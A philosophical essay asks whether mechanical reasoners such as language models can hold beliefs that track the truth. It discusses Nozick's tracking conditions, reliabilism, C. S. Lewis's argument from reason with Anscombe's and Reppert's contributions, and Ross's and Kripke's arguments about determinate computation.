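# Can a mechanical reasoner have beliefs that track the truth?

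## What it means for a belief to track the truth

A mechanical reasoner reaches its conclusions by a process in which physical or formal rules fix every step, or at least the probability of every step. Those rules can be stated in full without words like "true", "means" or "reason". A computer is the usual example, and a human being may be another if a complete physics of the brain is possible. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system can have beliefs, and about whether its beliefs, if it has any, depend on how the world is. Descartes thought that a machine might imitate speech but could never give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) starts from this remark. Programs now produce such answers, and the debate has shifted from the answers themselves to what produces them.

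Suppose a user asks a program who the mayor of a town is, and it correctly prints "Alvarez". This leaves three questions open. The first is whether any state of the program is about Alvarez or the town, or whether the letters have meaning only for the user. The second is whether the program would have printed a different name if someone else had been mayor. The third is whether it printed "Alvarez" because of evidence for that answer, such as a report of the election result, or through a process that has no bearing on who the mayor is.

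The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. A weather vane varies with the wind, but nobody thinks it has reasons. Someone who correctly guesses the mayor's name has a true thought about the mayor, but would have made the same guess whoever held the office.

### Aboutness, content and reasons

A belief is a state of taking something to be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes outright belief from high confidence. For example, a voter can consider one candidate the favourite without yet believing that she will win. A belief's content is what it represents as being so, and this determines what would make the belief true or false. The belief that Alvarez is mayor is true if she is mayor and false otherwise.

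Intentionality is the philosopher's word for aboutness, and has nothing special to do with intending. A belief about Paris has it, and so does the word "Paris" on a signpost. The signpost's intentionality is called derived because it comes from the people who put the sign up and read it. A state has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, whether or not anyone interprets it. Nearly everyone grants that a computer's output has derived intentionality. Much of the dispute over machine beliefs is about whether any machine has the original kind.

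A state that is about something can be wrong about it. Rain wets pavement, so wet pavement carries information about rain. If a burst pipe wets the pavement instead, a belief that it has rained is mistaken, but the pavement itself has made no mistake. Philosophers call this kind of error misrepresentation, and Millière and Buckner treat the capacity for it as what separates a representation from a mere effect. Any theory of content therefore has to explain how a state can be wrong about what it represents.

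Someone can have good reasons for a belief without holding it because of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores all of it, and comes to believe that the neighbourhood is dangerous when a black cat crosses the street. Her belief may be true, but she doesn't base it on her evidence. A machine can likewise have evidence for an answer in its memory but produce the answer without using that evidence.

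### Nozick's four conditions

The phrase "tracks the truth" comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of part of a book he had published in 1981, asks what must connect a true belief to a fact before the belief counts as knowledge. His answer has four parts. In the version tied to a method, which Williams (2017), in *Still stuck on the Backward Clock*, quotes and discusses, a person S knows a proposition p by method M when:

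1. p is true.
2. S believes, by M, that p.
3. If p were false and S used M to settle whether p, S would not believe, by M, that p.
4. If p were true and S used M to settle whether p, S would believe, by M, that p.

A true belief tracks the truth when the last two conditions hold. Both are subjunctive, meaning that they concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Philosophers often evaluate them using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone, ranked by how much they resemble the actual world. The third condition holds if S does not believe p in the worlds most like ours in which p is false. A far-fetched world in which S would be fooled does not count against the belief if p is false in some much closer world.

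The first two conditions state that p is true and that S believes it. The fourth adds that S would also believe p in similar worlds where p is true. Nozick adds it to handle the case of a man floating in a tank, whose operators stimulate his brain directly and make him believe that he is in a tank. The belief is true, and it meets the third condition because nobody would give it to him if he were outside the tank. But the operators could as easily have made him believe he was at home in bed. His belief does not respond to the fact that he is in the tank, even though that fact is part of its cause. It fails the fourth condition because in worlds very like his own he is in the tank and does not believe it.

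*Nozick's defense of closure* quotes another of Nozick's cases, which shows why the third condition needs to mention a method. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill or dead, the family would have told her he was well, to spare her distress. If the condition did not mention methods, she would fail it and so would not know that the boy in front of her is healthy, which is absurd. But her method is looking at him, and if he had been sick and she had looked at him, she would not have come to believe he was well.

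Bertrand Russell's stopped clock illustrates the four conditions. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a person looks at a clock whose hands stand at twelve and believes that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock broke exactly twelve hours earlier. The first two conditions hold, because the belief is true and the person holds it. The third fails, because at ten past twelve the hands would still stand at twelve and the person would still believe that it is noon. The fourth holds, because at noon a clock stuck at twelve will always produce the right belief. If a working clock hung there instead, the person would have the same experience and form the same belief, but the belief would track the truth. The difference lies wholly in how the belief is connected to the time of day, so nobody could find it by examining the person's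 head alone.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. The program splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and recalculates the lists. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The weights first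 get their values in pretraining, when the network receives the beginnings of passages from a vast body of text, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable.

Pretraining produces a system that continues text plausibly but is not much use for anything else. In post-training, its makers train it first on examples of questions with good replies, then on feedback. People, or a second model trained to predict their preferences, rate several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-rated answers more likely. Many recent models are then trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so these steps let it work on problems that are too long for a single pass through its layers.

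### A model with old data

Suppose the program that printed "Alvarez" is a language model without access to a search engine. Its training text ends in March, when Alvarez was mayor. The town votes for mayor in June, and the user asks for the mayor's name in September. Whether the model has beliefs is in dispute, but we can treat its answer as expressing a belief and ask whether that belief tracks the truth.

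If a challenger called Brandt won in June, the answer is false and the first condition fails. If Alvarez won again, the answer is true. But the training text was all written by March, so it could have been identical had Brandt won, and the model would still have printed "Alvarez". In this respect the model is like the stopped clock. A sailor who left port in March and has had no news since is in the same position, so the problem does not depend on the reasoner's being a machine. The fourth condition depends on how stable the answer is. If a trivial rewording of the question makes the model print another name, there are close worlds in which Alvarez is mayor and the model does not say so. Millière and Buckner report that this kind of instability is one reason philosophers doubt that language models have settled beliefs.

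The result is different if the question is who was mayor in March. If somebody else had been in office then, newspapers and council minutes would have named that person, the training text would have been different, and the model's answer very likely would have been too. The model can therefore track the truth about March but not about September, even though it gives the same name from the same weights. Adding a search engine creates a new method, which must meet the conditions separately. The model's answer will then track the truth about as well as the pages the search returns.

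Some philosophers would object that the third condition is too strong here. Suppose there was no vote in June and Alvarez is in the middle of her term. In every world close to ours she is still mayor in September, so the model could not easily have been wrong. Its belief is then safe in the sense Ernest Sosa made prominent, meaning that it is true in every nearby world where the model holds it. The belief still fails the third condition, because the model would also hold it in the nearest world where Alvarez is out of office, however distant that world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most epistemologists today reject the third condition as a requirement for knowledge, chiefly because of what it implies about sceptical fantasies. Under this condition George, who has hands, would know that he has them, but he would not know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon,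 since such a victim would also believe he wasn't one. Few people are willing to accept both conclusions.

### Reliability

Tracking is a relation between one belief and one fact, while a method's reliability is the share of the beliefs it produces that are true in the conditions where someone uses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* calls a process reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs, or a high ratio of true to false ones, and distinguishes this global standard from local ones, which assess the particular belief.

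A method can be extremely reliable and still produce a belief that does not track the truth. In a lottery with one winning ticket in ten million, a player who concludes from the odds that her ticket will lose is almost certain to be right. But if she held the winning ticket, she would see the same odds and believe the same thing. Similarly, a medical program that always answers "no" when asked whether a patient has a certain rare disease would almost always be right, but it would miss every patient who has the disease.

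A belief can also track the truth without being knowledge, as a case from Williams shows. You nap every afternoon between four and five and tell the time on waking by a clock that has always worked. Today a fault made the hands jump to five o'clock at four and then run steadily backwards. You wake at half past four, the only moment in the hour when the clock is right, and believe that it is half past four. Had you woken a minute later, the clock would have shown 4:29 and you would not have believed that it was half past four. All four conditions hold. Yet at any other moment in that hour the method would have given you a false belief, and it seems plain that you do not know the time. Defenders of Nozick reply that the fourth condition fails after all, since the clock might have gone blank for a minute at half past four. Williams answers that the condition covers only slight changes to the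 situation, and that this is not a slight change. The wording of the condition appears to support him. If so, tracking is too weak to define knowledge, and it is also too strong if the epistemologists who favour safety are right. It is still an exact description of one way in which a belief can depend on a fact, and the dispute about machines requires such a description whatever knowledge turns out to be.

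This distinction matters when reading the accuracy scores that developers publish. A score of 95 per cent on a set of factual questions measures reliability on questions like those in the set. It does not show which of the correct answers would have changed if the facts had been different. Reliability also depends on how broadly the method is described. When the model in the mayor example printed "Alvarez", it was both "answering factual questions" and "naming officeholders six months after the training text ends". The first may be a reliable process, but the second is less reliable.

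### Why mathematics needs another test

Nozick's third condition, that S would not believe p if p were false, does not help with necessary truths. Since 42 × 17 = 714 is true in every possible world, there is no world in which S believes it falsely. On the usual reading of such conditionals, the condition therefore holds trivially, whoever S is and whatever method S uses. Nozick himself accepted that it adds nothing in these cases. Safety in its simplest form has the same defect, because if p is true in all worlds, it is true in all the nearby worlds where S believes it.

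The fourth condition rules out some bad methods, but it is not enough by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The coin selects the true equation, but it could easily have landed the other way, and then the person would not have believed that 42 × 17 = 714. However, a pocket calculator with its display stuck at 714, the arithmetical version of the stopped clock, passes all four conditions. Anyone who uses it to work out 42 × 17 will believe the right answer, and would do so in every close world as well.

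If we enter 42 × 18, the calculator still displays 714 instead of 756, which shows that its correct answer to 42 × 17 did not depend on the arithmetic. Duncan Pritchard's version of the safety condition covers necessary truths by requiring, roughly, that the method S used not lead S, in close worlds, to a false belief about some other proposition. This is easy to test in a language model. The line "42 × 17 = 714" may well occur in its training text, so a correct answer to that multiplication alone cannot distinguish calculation from recall. Correct answers to many neighbouring multiplications, including some that nobody is likely to have written down, are much better evidence that the model's answers depend on the arithmetic.

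### The positions in dispute

Two arguments, if sound, would show without any testing that a machine cannot have beliefs that track the truth. C. S. Lewis held that a belief cannot be the product of reasoning if non-rational causes fully explain it. James Ross held that no physical process determines which function it computes, so no purely physical process can be an act of formal thought.

Other positions concern what a system's states are about and whether it understands. John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment describes a man who follows rules for arranging Chinese characters he cannot read. Searle uses it to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning. The debate over grounding is about what connects symbols to the things they stand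 for, beyond their relations to other symbols, and whether a system that has learned from text alone can have that connection. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best predict and make sense of its behaviour.

The remaining disagreements are partly empirical. Some philosophers think that training a machine to produce successful output will tend to give it true beliefs, while others think that it selects only for output that succeeds. Some researchers look for beliefs inside the network. They train simple classifiers, called truth probes, to predict from the network's activations whether a statement is true, and they also change the activations to check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests that a state must pass to count as belief-like. Paul Boghossian's Taking Condition requires a reasoner to take the premises to support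 the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. A machine might fail to do this even if all its answers tracked the truth.

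## The argument that mechanical causes leave no room for reasons

When the program in the mayor example printed "Alvarez", electrical events in a chip caused every letter. An engineer could explain the whole output in terms of those events without mentioning evidence. If that explanation is complete, nothing seems to be left for reasons to explain. The argument from reason generalises this worry. Its defenders use it against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, and most of them conclude that human reason comes from God. Arthur Balfour, later the British prime minister, published a version in 1879, but the best known is by C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer. Both wrote about human minds, but if their reasoning is sound, it applies to any mechanical reasoner.

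### Lewis's first version and Anscombe's objections

Lewis set out the argument in his 1947 book *Miracles*. *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) quotes its central rule, that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. People apply a similar rule in ordinary life. *A summary of Lewis-Anscombe (at least in part)* (Reppert, 2021) retells Lewis's example of two people who both believe that the neighbour's black dog is dangerous. One has seen the dog muzzled and noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other has been terrified of black dogs since one bit her in childhood. We discount her belief once we know its cause. Lewis argued that naturalists must discount every belief in the same way, because on their view the motions of atoms in the brain produce all beliefs. That would include the belief in naturalism, so a successful argument for naturalism would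 show that no argument can prove anything.

On 2 February 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe read a reply to Lewis at Oxford's Socratic Club. According to Smilde, she agreed that naturalism in Lewis's sense was untenable but thought his argument against it was faulty. She objected that Lewis had confused irrational causes with merely non-rational ones. An irrational cause, such as wishful thinking or a childhood fright, tends to produce false beliefs, so finding one behind a belief is a reason to doubt it. A non-rational cause, such as the firing of a neuron, has no such tendency. She also asked what Lewis could mean by doubting the validity of reasoning in general, since we tell valid arguments from invalid ones by examining them, and naturalism does not prevent that.

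Anscombe's most far-reaching objection was to Lewis's assumption that one full explanation of a belief excludes any other. She replied that an explanation is full when it answers the question someone asked. Someone who asks why you think the dog is dangerous wants your reasons, so an account of your neurons would not help, while a physiologist who asks what produced the belief wants its causes. Taliaferro (2025), in *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, quotes her conclusion that if a man has good reasons and they are "genuinely his reasons", his thought is rational whatever its causes.

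The difficulty lies in the phrase "genuinely his". Ingrid, who ignored her evidence and went by the black cat, had good reasons for her belief, but they were not her reasons for believing. The natural way to distinguish her from someone who uses the evidence is to say that the evidence caused the other person's belief. Reppert points out that it was popular in the 1950s to deny that reasons are causes, but most naturalists now follow the American philosopher Donald Davidson in holding that they are. These naturalists cannot separate reasons from causes as Anscombe did, so they have to explain how one thing can be both.

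### Two senses of "because"

Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. He kept its first six paragraphs, replaced the remaining ten with twenty-five new ones, and stopped calling natural causes irrational in the chapters that make the argument. The new version begins with an ambiguity in the word "because". "The pavement is wet because it rained" gives a cause. "It must have rained, because the pavement is wet" gives a ground, which is a fact that supports the conclusion. The wet pavement did not cause the rain. Lewis called the first sense cause-and-effect and the second ground-and-consequent.

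Lewis held that reasoning must involve both logical grounds and causes. Each step must follow logically from earlier ones, since otherwise the conclusion could be true only by a fluke. But each step is also an event in somebody's mind, and events have causes. Lewis asked what good grounds for a belief, even if they exist, have to do with the belief's actually occurring. For a naturalist, the belief is one link in a chain of causes that began with the universe, and Lewis could not see how a lack of grounds would stop it from occurring. He thought that in genuine knowledge the truth known must determine the act of knowing, and that a purely natural process has no place for such an act.

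The revised argument is harder to answer than the 1947 version. Lewis now grants that non-rational causes need not lead to error, and that a belief may have both a causal explanation and a justification, but he asks what connects the two. Anscombe considered the revision a real improvement. In 1981 she complained that Lewis had not explored the idea of an act of knowing determined solely by what is known, but she also wrote that nobody yet had an answer to his question. Accounts differ on who won their debate, and Smilde notes that both reportedly claimed to have won.

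### Reppert's version

The American philosopher Victor Reppert has done most to revive Lewis's argument. In *The Argument from Reason*, Reppert (1998) argues that if anyone ever accepts a conclusion because of an argument, the sentences must have meanings, people must be able to grasp those meanings and accept or reject them, and the same person must persist from the first step to the last. He adds two conditions about causes, which are the hardest to reconcile with mechanism.

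One version of the argument concerns mental causation. When someone reasons to a conclusion, accepting the premises must help cause them to accept it, and must do so because of the premises' content. Reppert gives the example of a baseball that breaks a window. The ball's weight and speed explain the breakage. If the ball is also from Sandy Koufax's fourth no-hitter, a collector will prize it, but the window would have broken anyway. If brain states have effects only through their electrical and chemical properties, their content might make no more difference to what they cause than the ball's history made to the window.

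The other condition is the psychological relevance of logical laws. A reasoner must recognise that a rule of inference is correct, and this recognition must affect what she concludes. Reppert (2009) argues in *Victor Reppert on What Governs Reason* that if the laws of physics settle what every particle in the brain does, then the laws of logic do not ultimately govern thought. There is also a problem about how a brain could come to know the laws of logic. A contradiction cannot be true anywhere, but a brain interacts only with particular things in particular places.

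Oppy (2022), in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, sets out premises that he draws from a book Reppert published in 2003. With an intermediate step made explicit, the argument runs:

1. No belief is rationally inferred if non-rational causes can fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, non-rational causes can fully explain every belief.
3. So if naturalism is true, no belief is rationally inferred.
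4. We have good reason to accept naturalism only if we can rationally infer it from good evidence.
5. So there is no good reason to accept naturalism.

Richard Carrier, a naturalist, argues in Internet Infidels' *Critical Review of Victor Reppert’s Defense of the Argument from Reason* (2004) that the whole argument depends on premise 1, which he rejects. Graham Oppy, a philosopher who is also a naturalist, accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 2. He holds that beliefs are neural states and rational inference is a kind of neural processing, so an explanation in terms of those neural states includes rational causes.

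The two naturalists disagree less than it seems, because "non-rational" is ambiguous. The argument works only if the word has the same sense in both premises. It can describe a cause that someone could specify completely without mentioning reasons. In that sense premise 2 is true of any mechanism, but premise 1 needs a defence. It can also describe a cause that is not itself a piece of reasoning. Premise 1 is then plausible, but premise 2 is true only if no physical process is a piece of reasoning, which is the point at issue.

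The argument doesn't need steps 4 and 5 when it is applied to a computer. The rules of a mechanical reasoner by definition mention no reasons, so premise 1, in the sense that needs defending, directly implies that no computer infers anything rationally. Anyone can accept that conclusion without undermining their own position, although a naturalist who denied that people reason would not be entitled to offer arguments.

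### The computer objection

A pocket calculator appears to be a counterexample. Voltages fully explain why it displays 714 when someone enters 42 × 17. But if the calculator is working, the correct answer is not luck, because it would have displayed a different answer if the numbers entered had a different product. A wholly physical process can therefore give results that depend on the arithmetic. This refutes the supporting thought that a process with only non-rational causes could be right only by luck. It does not refute premise 1 itself, which is about beliefs and inferences, because the calculator may have neither.

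Reppert replies with the philosopher William Hasker's remark that a computer is no more an independent source of rational thought than a television set is of news. On Hasker's view, a computer extends the rationality of the people who design and use it. Engineers who understood multiplication arranged the circuits to match it, so a complete history of the answer 714 would include human reasoning.

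Reppert supports this by distinguishing two ways a physical explanation can be compatible with another kind of explanation. A physicist can describe a round peg entering a round hole without mentioning pegs or holes, but the structure she describes guarantees that the peg fits. A dollar bill, by contrast, is money because people treat it as money, not because of its physical structure. Reppert puts computers in the same category as money. If he is right, their "reasoning" is a matter of human convention, and the reasoning of the people who set up that convention remains unexplained.

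He is right that the display's meaning is derived. But once people have settled how to read the digits, whether the circuit multiplies correctly depends on its structure, just as the peg's fit does. So the designer reply makes a strong claim about borrowed meaning and a weaker one about borrowed procedure.

Internet Infidels' *Causes and Reasons* (2024) defends naturalism but accepts the reply about human minds. If human thought had a non-physical source, the success of the machines that humans build would indirectly come from that source too, so computers cannot prove that brains reason mechanically. This concession leaves open whether a machine, whatever its origin, can do what reasoning requires.

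### Systems that learned their procedures

Engineers don't write procedures for logic or multiplication into a language model. Any procedure it learns in training may be one that nobody on the team had thought of. The comparison with the television fails here, because a television shows only what a studio has already produced.

Someone who agrees with Hasker can say that the model got its procedure from the people who wrote its training text, which contains valid arguments because people reason. This is true, but it doesn't show that the model does not reason. A student who learns logic from a textbook also gets the rules from other people, and nobody concludes that she does not reason. If she differs from the model, it must be because she understands the rules, not because of where they came from.

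Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, allows that a language model can learn modus ponens, the rule that from "if P then Q" and "P" one may infer "Q", without anyone programming it in, but he denies that the model understands why the rule is correct. He argues that if the model had learned from carefully chosen bad arguments, the same method would have taught it to affirm the consequent, inferring "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". He concludes that the model is right only by accident, like someone who reads a broken clock at the right moment. He adds that retraining on fallacies would make the model stop using modus ponens, whereas a student who has followed a proof that the rule is sound would keep using it through months of bad arguments.

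As in the mayor example, whether the method is reliable depends on how broadly we describe it. Learning from any text at all is unreliable, but learning from text by people who mostly argue well may be reliable. A child with bad teachers would go wrong too. Menuge's point about retraining is more interesting, but the comparison is uneven because retraining alters the model's weights directly, while the student only hears the fallacies. A fairer test would put bad arguments in the model's prompt and see whether it resisted them. Even then, insight must involve more than resisting bad arguments, since no argument can change how a calculator multiplies, and a calculator has no insight. Menuge's remaining reason is that the model manipulates tokens without knowing what they mean, which is the worry that Searle's Chinese Room raises.

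### How steps driven by shape can preserve truth

Mechanists also have a positive answer to Lewis. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time, following a finite table of instructions. Each step depends only on the current symbol and the machine's current state. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor later used this idea to explain thought. He proposed that thoughts are symbols in the brain with a sentence-like physical structure, which determines what they cause. With the right rules, thoughts would cause one another in patterns that match the logical relations between their contents.

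Modus ponens shows how this works. Imagine a machine with a store of strings made of letters and arrows. It repeats four steps:

1. Find a string that has an arrow in the middle.
2. Compare whatever stands to the left of the arrow, character by character, with each of the other strings in the store.
3. If one of them matches exactly, copy whatever stands to the right of the arrow.
4. Add the copy to the store as a new string.

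Given R → W and R, the machine adds W. Its instructions concern only the shapes of marks, and a device that compared punched cards could carry them out. The letters can also be read as statements and the arrow as the logician's "if … then", which makes X → Y false only when X is true and Y is false.

| X | Y | X → Y |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
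| false | false | true |

In the truth table, X → Y and X are both true only in the top row, where Y is also true. So the step never leads from truths to a falsehood, whichever statements replace X and Y. A soundness theorem extends this from single steps to whole derivations. If the machine can derive A from a set of premises Γ (Γ ⊢ A), then A is true on every interpretation of the letters that makes all of Γ true (Γ ⊨ A). This holds because each line of a derivation is either a premise, which is true by assumption, or the result of applying the rule to earlier lines, and the table shows that if those lines are true, the new one is too.

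A machine that affirmed the consequent would be just as mechanical. It would write R when given R → W and W. This can go wrong, as in the third row, where X → Y and Y are true but X is false. The good machine differs from the bad one in the rule it physically embodies.

Lewis wondered how a lack of grounds could prevent a belief from occurring. If S replaces R in the machine's store, the stored strings no longer support W, so the comparison fails and the machine does not write W. David Kyle Johnson makes a similar point about brains in a paper published by Internet Infidels (2020). He holds that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that nothing mental can change unless something physical changes too. Removing someone's grounds would therefore require altering the neural process, and that would alter the conclusion.

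The theorem does not guarantee that W is true, because R might be false. It also applies only to systems that follow sound rules. A language model has no built-in rule of modus ponens, so only testing can show how often its output conforms to that rule.

It also leaves open what the symbols mean. R and W could stand for "it rained" and "the pavement is wet", or for "Alvarez won" and "Alvarez is mayor", and the machine would do exactly the same. Even the arrow's meaning is open. If we read X → Y as "X and Y", the step from X → Y and X to Y still preserves truth, so this rule alone doesn't show that the arrow means "if". James Ross develops this difficulty much further in his argument about what physical processes compute.

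### What the naturalist replies leave standing

Carrier argues that Reppert commits two fallacies. The first is to treat the lack of a naturalistic explanation of inference as proof that none is possible. The machine above supports this criticism, because it provides part of an explanation that Lewis thought impossible. The second is to reason that because people often discredit a belief by citing its causes, any causal account of a belief discredits it. Carrier thinks a belief is doubtful when the process that produced it is bad at finding truth, whether or not that process is causal. This seems right, and it removes the main support for premise 1.

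Mental causation is a harder problem. Reppert cites the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's objection to Davidson that if an event has its effects only because of its physical properties, then its being a thought with a certain content contributes nothing. In the string machine, only shape has causal effects, and content merely matches it under a suitable reading. Oppy answers that content does matter. A frog's tongue tends to go out when there is something to eat, and he thinks this is partly because the frog's neural states represent its surroundings accurately enough. Whether that is a real explanation depends on whether a physical state can have content without an interpreter, a question that theories grounding content in function are meant to answer.

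The claim about logical laws also has two parts. A rule that works on the shape of sentences applies to sentences about the furthest nebula as readily as to sentences about Houston, so a machine can conform to a universal law without having been everywhere. But Reppert also requires the reasoner to recognise that the rule is correct, and the string machine recognises nothing. Boghossian's Taking Condition is a related requirement.

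In *Microphysicalism and Rationality* (2020), a thesis sympathetic to the argument, Van Dyk finds most of Hasker's and Reppert's versions incomplete and some mistaken about supervenience. In the version he defends, an inference justifies a belief only if the logical relation between the propositions plays a causal role in drawing the inference. The main objection is that logical relations do not seem able to cause anything. Van Dyk replies that the causation works through a conscious agent who grasps the relation and cannot be reduced to particles, and that it is not mechanical.

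Taliaferro makes a similar argument in 2025. He starts from Plato's *Phaedo*, in which Socrates, awaiting execution, says he is sitting in prison because the Athenians condemned him and he judged it best to stay, and that bones and sinews do not explain this. Taliaferro's own example is finding the smallest perfect number, which is the smallest number that equals the sum of its divisors other than itself. If someone answers "6" because she sees that 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, her grasp of this explains her answer, and he thinks a causal account that omits it is badly incomplete. Peter van Inwagen, another critic of the argument, argues that principles of logic are abstract objects, which do not influence anything. Taliaferro agrees that the number doesn't influence anything, but says that the person's grasp of it does.

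A short program can find the same answer by adding up the divisors of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn and stopping at the first match. Its output depends on the arithmetic, as hers does, so Taliaferro needs a further reason to deny that it grasps anything. He appeals to what reasoning is like for the person doing it. He concedes that this will not persuade philosophers who distrust such evidence, and that his argument does not rule out a naturalism in which irreducible mental reasoning emerges from physical processes. Such evidence is also of little use in judging a machine, because nobody can directly observe whether a program has a point of view.

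## The argument that no physical process settles what it computes

The string machine that applies modus ponens would behave in the same way whether its arrow meant "if" or "and". James Ross, who taught philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, held that something similar is true of every physical process. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, concluded that human thinking cannot be wholly physical. His main defender is the philosopher Edward Feser. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, condenses the argument into three lines:

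1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and reasoning by modus ponens. A function assigns an output to every input, and a process is determinate in Ross's sense if it realises one function and excludes every function incompatible with it. This is unrelated to determinism. Someone who is really adding, for example, is not doing something else that has merely agreed with addition so far. Ross allows that thinking may need a brain but denies that it could consist entirely of what happens in the brain.

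### Plus and quus

Ross bases his claim about physical processes partly on an example from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke invents a function called quus, written here as ⊕:

- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

So 2 ⊕ 2 = 4 and 52 ⊕ 3 = 55, as with plus, but 68 ⊕ 57 = 5, whereas 68 + 57 = 125. If a woman has never added a number as large as 57, everything she has written with a "+" sign fits quus as well as it fits plus. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125, confident that she has always meant plus by the sign. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus. She may remember telling herself "I mean plus", but the sceptic can ask what she meant by "plus". Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but everyone has some largest number they have added so far, and the sceptic can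 set the threshold above it.

Suppose a pocket calculator cannot accept or display any number above 99,999,999. We can define a function that matches addition whenever the inputs and the sum fit on the display, and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the calculator will show is consistent with both addition and this function. If we enter 99,999,999 + 1, it shows an error sign, which is neither 100,000,000 nor 5, so its behaviour at the limit doesn't favour either function.

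Malfunctions make it even harder to say what a machine computes. Suppose a worn contact makes the calculator show 13 for 7 + 5. We would call this a malfunction, but a machine built to compute some other function could show 13 when working correctly. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, takes up Kripke's point that an output is a malfunction only relative to the program the machine is running. So to call the 13 a malfunction, we would already need to know which program the machine is running, which is what we were trying to find out.

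For Ross, such examples only illustrate a deeper contrast between addition and what a machine does. Addition has a definite result for infinitely many pairs of numbers, including pairs that nobody will ever add. A machine produces only finitely many results, and it cannot do both what it does and everything it might have done. He concludes that a machine "adds the way puppets walk" and merely simulates addition.

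### Whether the calculator adds

On Feser's milder reading, the calculator does add, but its physical properties alone do not make this so, and the intentions of its designers and users are also needed. The physicist Robert Oerter objects in *What Does Ross Say?* (2013) that this is not what Ross wrote, quoting Ross's statement that "the machine never adds". Ross reasons that if nothing settles which of several incompatible functions a machine realises, it realises none of them. Oerter is right about the text, since Ross also says that a machine cannot add even in principle, and in a footnote that machines process signals while people process numbers.

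Feser's version is easier to believe, since he holds that a calculator counts as adding only because of what people intend, much as the word "Paris" on a signpost gets its meaning from people. But a materialist can accept that version too, because materialists also believe that designers have intentions. They deny only that intentions are immaterial, and the calculator example gives them no reason to think otherwise.

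Oerter also imagines a woman, Hilda, who can add. He argues that if the physical facts about a calculator do not settle whether it adds, then the physical facts about Hilda do not settle whether she adds, and by Ross's reasoning she does not add either. Feser replies that this would follow only if Hilda were purely physical, which is the point in dispute. Both sides agree that machines are purely physical and that Hilda thinks formally. From this and his two premises, Ross infers that machines do not think formally and that Hilda is not purely physical.

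That reply shows that Ross is not being inconsistent. But an observer has the same kind of evidence about Hilda as about the calculator, a finite record of answers that includes some mistakes. We can know that her thinking is determinate only if something other than her performance shows it.

### Whether thought escapes Kripke's sceptic

Kripke's puzzle is about people rather than machines. His sceptic argues that nothing in a person's behaviour, sensations or mental images makes it true that she means addition by "plus". Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, agrees that no fact about the individual constitutes this meaning. His solution is that we say she means addition when her use of the word agrees with her community's. Ross's argument works only if the sceptic's conclusion holds for physical things but not for thought.

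Feser tries to explain the difference. In the Aristotelian tradition to which he and Ross belong, sensations and mental images are bodily, so he agrees that they don't settle what they mean, but he holds that concepts are another kind of thing. Smoke is a sign of fire, yet we can describe its chemical composition without mentioning fire. A concept, he says, has no nature apart from its meaning, so it lacks the gap between sign and meaning that the sceptic needs. Kripke had considered such a reply and thought it desperate, because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could rule out every quus-like reading. Feser answers that this seems mysterious only to someone who expects meaning to reduce to something else.

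Ross himself argues that it is absurd to deny that people think determinately. If people only simulate modus ponens, nobody has ever reasoned validly, including the philosophers who defend that view. And to deny that anyone adds, a person must understand what adding would be, which already requires the determinate thinking she denies.

Peter Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, raised objections to Ross that he extended in a later reply to Feser. One is that a naturalist does not need determinate meanings and can instead say that people mean the same as we do as long as their words do not provoke blank stares and rolled eyes. Feser answers convincingly that beginners in logic often nod at invalid arguments that affirm the consequent, but stare at a valid argument such as "the sky must be blue, because either it is blue or 2 + 2 = 5, and 2 + 2 is not 5". Stares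 also have to be interpreted, just as words do.

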